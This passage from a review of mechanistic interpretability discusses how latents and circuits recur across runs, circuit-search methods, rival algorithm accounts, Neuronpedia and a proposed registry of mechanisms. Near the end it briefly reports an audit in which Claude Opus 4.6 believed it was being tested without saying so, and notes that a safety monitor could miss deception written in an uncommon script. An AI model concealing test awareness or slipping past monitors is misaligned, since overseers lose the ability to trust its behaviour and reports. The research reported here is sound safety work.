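About half of the latents in the GPT-2 study reappeared in nearly every run, so researchers could reasonably use one name for all copies of each one within that model. They would have to report the matching threshold, since raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 can turn a match into a non-match.

Naming a subspace makes sense when many features are crowded into a small region and each training run divides that region differently. The clearest example so far comes from artificial data. For real models, researchers would first have to divide the broad region into smaller parts and show that those parts also recur across runs.

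A family could keep a name such as "base64" in use when a larger dictionary splits the latent. Leask and colleagues already group latents from two dictionaries by similarity, using a rule that others can repeat. But a different threshold would give different families, and the "pool" group shows that latents can belong together statistically for a reason that has little to do with what they represent. A family is therefore a classification, and researchers should be free to dispute it without changing its members' identifiers.

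None of these options allows a name to pass automatically from one model to another. The comparison of Qwen and DeepSeek supports shared names for what a set of neurons responds to, with a separate record of where those neurons are in each model. In every case, it would be safer to store the automatic label, its score and the languages tested separately from the name, so that somebody can correct the label "references to coffee" without breaking every citation of latent 30028.

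## Experiments on whether two circuits are the same mechanism

Circuits are harder to match than latents because there is more to compare. Two latents from one model match if their directions are close enough. Two circuits can have the same effect even though their parts differ, and parts that they share can play different roles in each. When researchers search one model repeatedly for the circuit behind a single behaviour, they often find circuits with few connections in common.

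### How researchers find a circuit

Most searches use activation patching, which takes three runs of the model. Suppose GPT-2 Small reads a sentence in which John and Mary go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone. Researchers first record every component's activation as the model predicts "Mary". They then run an altered sentence that no longer indicates the answer, for example because a third name replaces John's second mention. Finally, they run the altered sentence again but restore one component's activation from the original run. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, give a typical score:

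effect of component *k* = *F*(altered run with *k* restored) − *F*(altered run)

*F* might measure the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". If *F* is 4 for the original sentence, 0 for the altered one and 3 for the altered one with a certain head's original activation restored, that head's effect is 3 of the 4 points the alteration removed. Researchers can also insert a component's activation from the altered run into the original run to test whether the model needs that component.

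A widely used algorithm called ACDC automates the search. It goes through the connections between components one at a time, replacing the value each one carries with its value from the altered run. If this shifts the model's predictions by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the connection. The remaining connections form the circuit.

The result of an experiment can depend on what replaces the original activations. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in a small model answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 activations with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect, because the neurons output nearly the same numbers for every question. The neurons affect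 the answer, but there is no sign that they carry information about a particular country.

### Why several circuits can pass the same test

Suppose a model has two connections, A and B, and either is enough to produce the right answer. A search that tries deleting A first will remove it, because this changes little while B remains, and must then keep B. A search that starts with B keeps A instead. Both circuits reproduce the behaviour, but neither shows that the model had two routes.

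Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found many cases where several circuits copied a network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations.

Language models are too large to check exhaustively, but researchers can search for alternative circuits. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found one subgraph of GPT-2 that handled the John and Mary sentences, then found a second by penalizing reuse of the first one's connections. Each subgraph got every sentence right with all other connections set to zero. The subgraphs had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96, or 4.1% of the distinct connections across both.

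GPT-2 therefore contains at least two subgraphs that can each do the task alone, though it may not normally use both. When the researchers deleted either subgraph from the full model, accuracy fell to about 46%, close to chance for a choice between two names. Most of the other subgraph remained in each case, so neither is a simple backup for the other.

Yavuz found alternatives among individual neurons too. Three small models answered riddles such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Copying in the activations of 12 neurons from a simpler question, which asked who the main character is, often changed the answer from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the model's preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common each changed it as well. This happened mostly when the model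 had low confidence in its original answer, although Yavuz chose the cut-off for low confidence after seeing some of the results.

### Seventy-five circuits for copying words

If a circuit search finds different circuits for different inputs, the model may be using different mechanisms, or the search may have picked different routes through one mechanism. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, designed an experiment to tell these possibilities apart. Each prompt had five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five words again. The model had to predict the target, which an induction head would help it do.

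The researchers kept the task the same and varied how common the prompts' words were in the models' training text. They used four bands of words, from rare to common, and matched the bands for word length. Four conditions each used words from a single band, and a control condition drew on all four bands in proportion to how common the words were. The researchers ran ACDC three times per condition, with fresh samples of words, on five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

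The circuits differed between bands only slightly more than they differed between repeated runs. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of their combined connections on average, compared with 36.6% for two from different bands. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were also bigger. A researcher looking only at structure could have concluded that the models copy rare and common words differently.

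Makou and colleagues then tested the effects of these differences. They started with the connections that appeared in all five conditions and added those found in only one. In the largest model, the additions raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the band they came from and by 73.3 points on the others. Across the five models, 81% to 97% of the benefit carried over to other bands. Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Connections that appeared in all five recovered 71% in the smallest model and 14% in the largest.

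In another test, Makou and colleagues took the model's internal state from a prompt in one band and inserted it while the model processed a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted state at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band. The researchers call this combination of different structure and matching function "phantom specialization".

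In the largest model, however, circuits for more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer words, while circuits for rarer words scored 92.1% on more common ones. The researchers attribute this difference to size, since the larger circuits contain most of the connections in the smaller ones. That is plausible, but it means a circuit found with common words can leave out part of how the model copies rare ones.

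Finding no difference in function would mean little if the tests could not detect one, so Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six of the ten models, disabling the attention heads damaged only the copying, and disabling the other main type of component damaged only the memorised answers, so the two rules used different parts. They then ran the full procedure on these six models. Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their connections and worked on each other's test prompts. Circuits for different rules shared 21%, and the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

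The measured accuracy also depended heavily on the scoring method. Strict scoring keeps only the connections that the search selected. Looser scoring, common in earlier work, keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected connection. In the largest model, the core common to all five conditions had an accuracy of about 12% under strict scoring and about 97% under loose scoring. A catalogue that recorded only the loose score could therefore make an incomplete circuit look nearly perfect.

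The study covers one family of models and one kind of variation in the input. In a smaller replication on subject-verb agreement, circuits again transferred broadly between bands, but circuits for rarer words were not consistently bigger. ACDC keeps or removes each connection at all positions in the text at once, so the tests could miss a difference between two bands that use the same connection at different positions. The tests also did not examine features inside a component. The two-rule task was artificial, and rival mechanisms in an ordinary language model may be harder to separate.

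*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) challenges the idea that differing circuits are usually interchangeable. Mahale searched GPT-2 Small for the circuit behind the John and Mary sentences using 15,840 combinations of published settings, 7,561 of which produced a circuit. Half of all pairs of circuits shared at most 4% of their connections. About 48% of the circuits were mainly in the early layers and 44% in the late layers. The sentences that two circuits got right overlapped hardly more than they would by chance (a kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

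Some of that disagreement comes from poor circuits, since the smallest had ten connections and were right about half the time. But kappa stayed below 0.05 even for large circuits with about 95% accuracy. Makou and colleagues report that pairs of their circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts, but two circuits that are each right 90% of the time and make unrelated mistakes would agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Such agreement is weak evidence for a shared mechanism, so their case depends on the transfer and swapping tests, which Mahale did not run. The two studies are compatible if circuits found with one good set of settings are interchangeable and circuits found with very different settings often are not.

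### Families of circuits within one task

Both studies look for circuits that cover many prompts at once. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) instead traces a separate circuit for each prompt. For each attention head, the method finds the earlier components that made the head attend where it did, and the directions, or signals, through which they did so.

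In GPT-2 Small, the circuits for the John and Mary task fell into two recurring families, depending on whether the name to be supplied came first or second in the opening pair. In Pythia-160M, they fell into more, smaller families that depended on the wording of the sentence. In another model, tested in four languages, the circuits for different languages shared many components but used partly different signals. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, though there were only six pairs of languages to compare.

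The biological codes would leave researchers to decide whether to split these families under separate names. The work on word frequency suggests some conditions for doing so. Circuits from different groups should differ more than circuits found by repeated searches within one group. A circuit from one group should also fail, or do clearly worse, on the other group's inputs. The test should also have detected a difference in a case where one was known to exist. Feucht and colleagues' division of induction heads has this kind of support, because disabling each set of heads damaged a different ability.

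The families in GPT-2 Small only partly meet these conditions. They are clearly distinct, and Franco and colleagues can describe how their signals differ as well as their connections. But Makou and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether a circuit from one family works on the other's prompts. For now, it would be reasonable to record the families as variants of one circuit.

### Two accounts of one network

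Researchers can also disagree about a circuit when they study the same kind of network on the same task. One such dispute concerns networks trained to combine permutations, or rearrangements, of five items. There are 120 such permutations, and applying one after another has the same result as applying a single permutation. The network receives two permutations and has to output the single permutation equivalent to applying both in order.

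Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network works with matrices. Mathematicians can represent each rearrangement *x* by a matrix ρ(*x*), so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. On this account, the network multiplies the matrices for its inputs, *a* and *b*, and scores each possible answer *c* by

score(*c*) = trace of ρ(*a*) ρ(*b*) ρ(*c*⁻¹)

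The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and *c*⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes *c*. The score is highest when *c* is the right answer, because the three matrices then cancel out.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the set-up and found a different mechanism. Almost every neuron received only a few distinct values, which sorted the rearrangements into sets called cosets, such as all those with item 5 in first place. A typical neuron adds one number for each input, and the two numbers cancel exactly when the combined rearrangement puts a certain item in a certain place. A positive total therefore rules out that placement. With 25 such tests, one for each pairing of item and place, the network can identify any of the 120 rearrangements.

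Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both groups had missed. The weights contain small sets of vectors, and the matrices in the first account swap the vectors in each set among themselves. Their main example has five vectors, evenly spaced in four dimensions. A rearrangement can only exchange these five, so its contribution to a neuron can take only five values, which explains the pattern that Stander and colleagues saw.

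To test their explanation, Wu and colleagues turned it into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network without trying all 14,400 pairs of inputs. If the explanation misses important structure, the program should give a weak guarantee or take as long as trying every pair. The program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks and ran three times faster than trying every pair. They could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier account alone. For the other 55% of networks, the explanation may be incomplete or the proof too loose.

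The accounts largely described different aspects of the same algorithm, although they had looked like rival algorithms. A catalogue that gave each one its own entry in 2023 would have listed one mechanism twice. Lan and colleagues cite the dispute in their call for auditing interpretability claims.

### Clock and pizza

Another pair of names comes from modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock. With a modulus of 59, for example, 40 + 30 gives 11. In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues described two algorithms that networks seemed to use for this, which they called the clock and the pizza. Both place the numbers round a circle. The clock adds the two angles. The pizza takes the midpoint between the two points and works out the answer from its direction. Their scores for a possible answer *c* are

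clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Here *w* sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are on the circle. Both scores are highest at the right answer, but the pizza's score has an extra factor that shrinks towards zero when *a* and *b* are on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint is then near the centre and barely indicates a direction, so the network has to rely on other circles with different spacing.

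Later work has tried to unify the two. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) compares both to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets someone identify a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. In a pizza network with a modulus of 59, one group of neurons favoured answers spaced about four apart, and groups with other spacings could narrow these down. A clock network did much the same. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of circuits and concluded that both network designs represent numbers in equivalent shapes and implement the same algorithm.

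These two papers make slightly different claims. The comparison with remainders treats clocks and pizzas as different in detail but the same at a more abstract level, so both names could remain as subdivisions of a broader kind. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues deny that the two designs produce distinct circuits at all, which would make the names synonyms when applied to those networks.

### Interpretive equivalence

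In all these disputes, researchers had to describe each algorithm before comparing them. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to compare two models without describing either. They call two interpretations equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

Nobody can list every such model, so their algorithm, Congruity, uses a sample. It makes variants of each model by changing components outside the circuit, which should leave the interpretation as it was. It then checks whether the internal representations of two variants of one model are closer to each other than to those of a variant of the other model. If the models share an interpretation, either comparison should be equally likely to come out closer. Each of *n* rounds makes two checks, one starting from each model, and *s* counts how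 often the variants of the same model were at least as close:

congruity = 1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|

Ten rounds give 20 checks. If variants of the same model are closer in all 20, *s*/*n* is 2 and the congruity is 0. If they are closer in 15, the congruity is 0.5, and if they are closer in 10, it is 1.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers whose mechanisms they already knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, built them as transformers and made 100 variants of each. Four of the programs sort the list, and two count to find duplicates. Congruity was high between variants of one program, averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs, and fell to 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. The score therefore reflected how closely related the programs were, but someone would still have to decide whether 0.43 is high enough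 for two mechanisms to share a name.

They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the John and Mary task, for which earlier studies had found a different circuit in each family. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, researchers could study a mechanism in Pythia-160M and apply the result to a model many times larger.

This case study is weaker evidence than the test with known programs. Models in a family share their training data and much of their design, which could make their representations similar even if their algorithms differed. Two cross-family pairs also scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva could offer only a possible reason. Their method for making variants relies on a published circuit to identify the parts that don't matter, and another search might have found a different circuit.

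### Three criteria for sameness

Researchers who call two mechanisms the same may mean that they have the same parts, the same causal role or the same algorithm. These criteria disagree about H9.9, a name mover head in GPT-2 Small. Franco and colleagues compared what it does when the missing name comes first in the opening pair and when it comes second:

| Criterion | What to compare | Result for H9.9 |
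|---|---|---|
| Same parts | Identifiers | Same, since it is one head |
| Same causal role | Effect on the output | Same, since it copies the missing name to the output in both cases |
| Same algorithm | How the head finds the name | Different, since it receives different signals |

When the missing name comes second, four earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair, and H9.9 detects that mark. When the name comes first, the mark would pick out the wrong person, and H9.9 relies on more general cues about repeated structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. But the signals also differed when they compared the signals' directions.

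The circuits for copying rare and common words show the opposite pattern, because they have different parts but, as far as the tests could detect, the same role and algorithm. Comparing only the parts would therefore classify the copying circuits as different mechanisms and the two uses of H9.9 as the same mechanism, probably wrongly in both cases.

The algorithm criterion is difficult to apply because whether two circuits match depends on how much detail the description includes. For example, the broad description "find the name that occurs once and copy it" fits H9.9 in both kinds of sentence. Sun and Toneva define an interpretation relative to a chosen level of detail. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, recommend describing mechanisms at a level that stays stable when researchers retrain a model or change its size. That would usually exclude individual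 neurons, though they note that even high-level mechanisms sometimes vary between training runs.

"Name mover head" describes a role, so the name still fits H9.9 in both kinds of sentence. "The circuit" for the John and Mary task implies a single procedure, but GPT-2 Small seems to have at least two at the level of detail that Franco and colleagues used.

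## Whether interpretability should have a formal registry

Researchers can already look up a latent by its number and send a colleague a link to it, for example on Neuronpedia, the website that supplied the labels Karne tested in Serbian. In 2026 Neuronpedia listed 40 models, let users search 50 million latents and other directions, and held more than five terabytes of data. The case for a formal registry depends on what Neuronpedia and similar tools don't already do.

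### What Neuronpedia records

Johnny Lin started Neuronpedia in 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. At first he asked the public to label them through an online game with leaderboards and an item shop. Players wrote over 10,000 labels, and half of these scored higher than GPT-4's. Lin (2025) explains in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that he closed the game in early 2024 because it served only one research question. By March 2025 the site had more than 50 million labels, and language models had written nearly all of them.

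A latent's identifier has the form model@dictionary:number, according to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*. Its example is latent 650 in a dictionary for layer 6 of GPT-2 Small. The latent's web address contains the same three parts, so an author can cite it without relying on a description. Display names are less reliable. In the 2026 list, the Gemma 4 models E2B and E4B have different identifiers but share the display name "Gemma-4-E2B".

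Neuronpedia's page for a latent shows the passages that activate it most and the output tokens it makes more or less likely. Visitors can test the latent on their own text, comment on it and add it to a list that others can open. Each label appears with the language model and method that produced it, and the user who requested it. For example, latent 512 in a layer 15 dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B has two labels. GPT-4o mini produced "web links and references to external resources", while Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced one about navigation elements and clickable parts of websites.

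Those two labels could both be right, but labels can also conflict over what should activate a latent. Neuronpedia lists three labels for another latent, including "URLs following certain words", "developer documentation links", and one about links to documentation or resources. A link to a shoe shop might fit the first but would not fit the second. The page doesn't mark any of them as preferred.

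Nobody checks most labels before they appear. Neuronpedia's page for one labelling method displays a recent result that begins with a heading and a string of tokens ("Lookout", "alan", "something", "locked") instead of a short description. In autumn 2025 Neuronpedia also refreshed the automatic labels for Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models. Because labels can change, anyone who quotes one should give the date as well as the latent's identifier.

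Neuronpedia has covered attention heads more fully since June 2026, when Lin and Chanin (2026) introduced a browser for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*. For Qwen3.6-27B, visitors can rank heads by scores such as the induction score or the previous-token score, and the site lists the top eight by layer and number. This is a quick way to find candidates, but it doesn't show which heads are induction heads, because even a model without any would have a top eight.

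### Shared dictionaries and circuit graphs

SAELens, an open-source library for training and loading sparse autoencoders, includes a list of published dictionaries. A researcher enters the names of a release and a dictionary in it, and the library downloads that dictionary's weights. Two laboratories can therefore study exactly the same latent, which they could not do if each trained its own dictionary.

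Researchers can share circuits using *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), a tool that draws the circuit behind a model's next token for a single prompt, such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". It relies on transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a block's output from its input. The tool calculates how much each active latent contributes directly to each later one, then removes the weakest nodes and connections. Users label the remaining latents and can merge those with similar roles into one "supernode". The web address stores the finished circuit and its labels, so users can share both by sending the link.

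The tool treats the model's attention pattern as fixed, so these graphs often don't show why a head attended where it did. The copy suppression head L10H7 would not be a node. Neuronpedia added circuit tracing with attention in April 2026, according to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*. A user who groups latents into a supernode is also classifying them, and another user may group them differently.

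Neuronpedia provides a common file format for graphs made with other software, and a validator that reports errors and missing fields. One field can name the set of dictionaries that the latents come from, which connects the graph to existing records. Authors who want the site to feature their graph ask by email or on Slack. The validator can confirm that a file is complete, but checking whether its labels are right requires experiments.

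| Function of a registry | Neuronpedia | SAELens list | Shared circuit graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Model, dictionary and number | Release and dictionary | Web address |
| Exact object | Points to a named dictionary | Downloads the weights | Can point to a named set of dictionaries |
| Source of a description | Model, method and user | None | The user who annotated it |
| Synonyms | Lists similar latents, but not rival names | None | None |
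| Status, such as disputed or withdrawn | None | None | None |
| Type for a named mechanism | None | None | None |
| Way to settle disputes | Comments only | None | None |

The existing tools identify objects well but record their names poorly. Someone who looks up an attention head finds its scores, but has to know the literature to learn that it has had three names.

These tools are also not guaranteed to last. Lin wrote that the structure of Neuronpedia's database had been changing significantly from week to week before he made its code public. Anthropic released *headvis*, its code for browsing heads, with a notice that it does not maintain the code or accept contributions. Research software can reasonably work this way, but a registry that authors cite needs a plan for keeping old addresses working.

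### Proposals for checking claims

Lan and colleagues propose a website where researchers would keep reviewing work after publication. It would collect results that rarely become papers, including failed experiments, replications and small corrections. One researcher they mention retested the circuit for the John and Mary sentences with a stricter method and recovered only a fraction of the original effect. That result appeared in a comment under a forum post, so people who read only the paper would not see it.

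On the proposed site, a claim could have a page that gathers evidence from several papers. Each claim would link to the claims it depends on, and people following it would get a warning if one of those turned out false. Guidelines would also have pages, where people could debate whether, for example, every circuit study should include a particular test. Reviewers would build public portfolios of their reviews, since checking other people's work currently does little for a career. The proposal also includes software that estimates how likely a claim is to be true, though Lan and colleagues want people to treat its scores as suggestions.

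This would give researchers a place to dispute claims, which existing tools mostly lack. The history of biological naming also suggests that two of its features are sensible. Users could keep separate "views" of what supports a claim, so the site would not have to impose one answer, and experts could revise the guidelines at any time. Voting is a weaker part of the plan, because public pages could hide claims that get enough votes against them, and an unpopular classification may still be correct.

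An ambiguous title would also make a claim page ambiguous. People arguing on a page about induction heads could have different heads in mind, so a review site would work better if it could link to records with fixed examples. No one has tried the proposal yet, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on active users they have not recruited.

The November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues describes the field's scope and standards as still evolving. It proposes a common framework for evaluating claims, with five dimensions and a protocol that combines them, and discusses the framework's limits. It also lists "interpretation vs. truth" as an open problem. If several descriptions of a network are equally good, a registry should not present any of them as the only one.

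The survey's diagram of the field colours a citation orange if the work was formally published and green if it has not been peer reviewed. This is a crude status field, but it would be easy to copy and gives readers some warning.

### An illustrative record

The record below is hypothetical, and its identifier and pass mark are invented. Its measurements are those McDougall and colleagues reported for L10H7, the head that makes a model less likely to repeat a word.

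| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | MECH-0001 |
| Name | Copy suppression head |
| Author and date | McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023 |
| Type | Layer 10, head 7 of GPT-2 Small, with a checksum for the exact model file |
| Test prompts | "All's fair in love and", plus a fixed sample of web text |
| Diagnostic test | Delete everything the head does except copy suppression. The rest must explain at least 60% of its direct effect |
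| Evidence | Weights: the head suppresses the attended token for 84.7% of the vocabulary. Intervention: 76.9% of the effect explained |
| Synonyms | Negative name mover head (2022); anti-induction head (2022, for some heads) |
| Other uses of these names | "Anti-induction" for copying backwards |
| Status | Name in use; nearly a quarter of the head's effect unexplained |

A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file. It has to cover the whole model because L10H7 reacts to what earlier layers are about to predict, and nobody could repeat the test without those layers. The head's own weights would be easy to save, as they form four tables of 768 × 64 numbers, or 196,608 in total apart from some offsets.

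The type would keep a name attached to its original example even if the diagnostic test changed. Suppose researchers later decide that the 60% pass mark is too lenient and raise it to 80%. L10H7, at 76.9%, would then fail. If the registry followed the zoological approach, L10H7 would keep the name, and the researchers would need a new one for the narrower group that passes. Without a type, "copy suppression head" could come to exclude the head that McDougall and colleagues coined it for.

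L10H7 already has two rival names. Wang and colleagues included it among their negative name mover heads in 2022, a year before the term "copy suppression" appeared. If a registry made L10H7 the type of both names, they would be synonyms whatever anyone later discovered about other heads, and strict priority would favour the older one. Researchers would then have to use a name that describes the head's effect on one kind of sentence. Zoologists accept worse names, but people in interpretability often read a name as a summary of what a part does. The gene committee's practice would suit them better. It gives each gene a permanent identifier, one approved name that curators can change, and a list of aliases.

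If someone called a different head, L11H10, a "repetition damper", that name would be a synonym of L10H7's existing name only under a classification that groups the two heads together. The record should therefore cite that classification.

Suppose a team discovers that L10H7 also makes a closing bracket less likely when no bracket is open. A head can have several functions, so "copy suppression head" would be an incomplete description of L10H7. It would be better to keep separate records for the head and the function, linked by an annotation that gives the evidence, as the Gene Ontology does for genes. L10H7 would then have two annotations, and papers that cite the first would need no correction.

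The team might instead show that both behaviours follow from one broader rule. Copy suppression would then become a special case of a larger category, so its classification would change, but its identifier and type could stay the same.

McDougall and colleagues' 2024 version reports copy suppression heads in Llama-2 models without establishing how they work. The registry could record each one as a proposed match for L10H7, with the head's address, the test and the score. If one such head reliably lowered the probability of repeated words but scored only 35% on the deletion test, its entry would record that it has the same causal role but failed the test for the same algorithm. This record would spare another team from repeating the experiment, and readers who care only about the role could still use the match. If the head passed, L10H7 would remain the type and the Llama-2 head would be another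 member of the group.

### What changes for a latent

A latent needs a fuller record because its existence depends on how researchers trained the dictionary. For example, latent 9463 in the layer 18 dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B responds to coffee in several languages. Its type would be a direction in an archived dictionary and the weights that determine when the latent is active. The record would also need the training text, the random seed, and the share of new training runs in which the latent reappeared, along with the threshold used for matching.

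The diagnostic test should include near misses. A good test for this latent would use sentences about coffee in English, German and Japanese, and sentences about coffins to distinguish it from the similarly labelled latent in layer 29. If a larger dictionary later splits the latent, curators could link it to the new latents without giving any of them its name.

Curators could not write a formal record for every direction. At ten minutes each, the 50 million directions that Neuronpedia can search would take about 8.3 million hours, or more than 4,600 years of full-time work for one person. Most should therefore keep only an identifier and an automatic label. A formal record makes sense for directions that researchers cite in papers or rely on in a monitor, a program that checks a model's activations for signs of trouble.

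### What a poor classification could cost

Researchers have documented a kind of mistake that could lead to each likely harm, but the harm itself is still mostly inferred.

| Cost | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated work | Two teams gave rival accounts of networks that combine permutations, and a third team showed that both were partly right | Shared records would have saved them time |
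| False generalisation between models | GPT-2 and Pythia models seem to handle the John and Mary sentences differently | Someone has applied a finding to the wrong model with serious results |
| False distinctions | Makou and colleagues' copying circuits had different parts but largely the same function | Separate names for such circuits would slow research |
| Monitors that trust a wrong label | Labels for latents have missed other meanings and failed more often in some scripts | A monitor in use has missed something for this reason |

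The evidence about repeated work is the weakest. The dispute over permutations arose because each team noticed a different part of the structure, and better names would not have revealed the rest. However, a registry might have made it clear sooner that the two accounts covered the same kind of network. Nobody has counted how often researchers rediscover a mechanism under a new name, so the amount of repeated work a registry would prevent is unknown.

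A wrong label could do the most damage where a safety team has built a monitor on it. For example, Karne's results suggest that a "deception" latent could miss deception written in a less common script. Such monitors are also becoming more important. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The more a model does this, the less a safety team can learn from reading its text.

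Some labels may describe nothing that a network has learned. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotional content, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem, since its main methods can all produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

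A registry could make this worse if it accepted entries because they seemed plausible, since an official record might make a weak label look settled. A test that wrongly passes one latent in a thousand would admit 50,000 false entries if run on 50 million latents. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and to test it against specific alternatives. A registry could apply this by asking contributors for a range instead of a single score, and for the result of the same test on a copy of the model with random weights.

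### Whether the field knows what to register

Nick Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In*, the 2020 essay that presented a neuron for both cat faces and car fronts as an example of unrelated things sharing a neuron. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he now argues that he and others misread this evidence. He blames most of the confusion on weak tools and flaws in InceptionV1's design. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, he finds 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, where he had earlier found almost none.

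If he is right, neurons are the units to study, and a registry of latents would catalogue the wrong ones. He calls the essay a working hypothesis, and what counts as "easy to interpret" varies from person to person. But a field is not ready to fix a list of kinds of mechanism while an experienced researcher can reasonably doubt its basic unit.

Biologists began naming species long before they had a theory to explain them. Strickland drafted his rules for naming animals in 1842, 17 years before Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. Darwin's theory changed what biologists thought a species was, but they kept most of the names because the rules did not depend on any explanation of why species exist. Naming rules for neural networks could likewise leave open how to classify the mechanisms inside them.

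The reply from biology is strong for attention heads and neurons but weaker for latents and circuits. Naturalists who disagreed about species could still agree that they were looking at one beetle. Researchers can likewise agree on what counts as one head or neuron, because engineers fixed those boundaries when they designed the model. But another training run may divide the same activations into different latents, and a circuit's boundary depends on the search that found it.

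### Short-lived models and different purposes

Neuronpedia listed 11 models in March 2025 and 40 in 2026. At this pace, curators could spend months describing mechanisms in models that few people still use. But Neuronpedia still lists GPT-2 Small, which dates from 2019. Palaeontologists also keep type specimens of extinct animals, and researchers can preserve a model's weights more exactly than a museum can preserve a bone.

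That works only when outsiders can obtain the weights. Neuronpedia features circuit graphs for Claude Haiku 3.5, but Anthropic has not released the model's weights, so other researchers can look at a graph but can't examine the network behind it. A registry could refuse types that outsiders can't examine, since allowing them would defeat much of the purpose of having types. It would then exclude many of the most capable models, where a mistaken label may matter most. A company could instead keep the weights private and run tests for outsiders on request. That would be better than nothing, but the organisation that made the claim would still control the type.

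Another objection is that the right categories depend on what people want to do with them. Barez and colleagues describe six research orientations, including seeking a complete account of a model and solving particular safety problems. Someone building a monitor might group every component that makes a false answer more likely, while someone tracing algorithms would separate components that work differently. Both groupings could be useful, and a registry can include both if it attaches names to types and records whose definition each author follows.

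The related worry that few people would maintain the records is harder to answer. Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved during 2025 from ambitious reverse engineering towards solving practical problems directly, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). A team that judges a method by whether it works may not care whether a head has an agreed name. Lan and colleagues reply that somebody still has to define "works", and that a method can pass one benchmark and fail in use. This is a good argument for shared tests, but it gives such a team less reason to want shared names.

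### Free text in place of a list

A newer method may reduce the demand for catalogues altogether. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model to work as a pair. The first turns an activation *h* into a written description, and the second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation:

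*h* → text → *ĥ*

Training rewards the pair for making *ĥ* close to *h*. A sparse autoencoder also compresses and rebuilds an activation, but it must use a fixed dictionary. Here the compressed form is ordinary language, so there is no numbered list of latents to name. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents this as an advantage over sparse autoencoders and circuit graphs, whose outputs are complex and need further interpretation.

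In three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative as training went on. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested and did not say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported this finding with independent methods. They needed to because training does not explicitly reward a description for being faithful or even readable, so a description can help the second copy rebuild the activation and still mislead a person.

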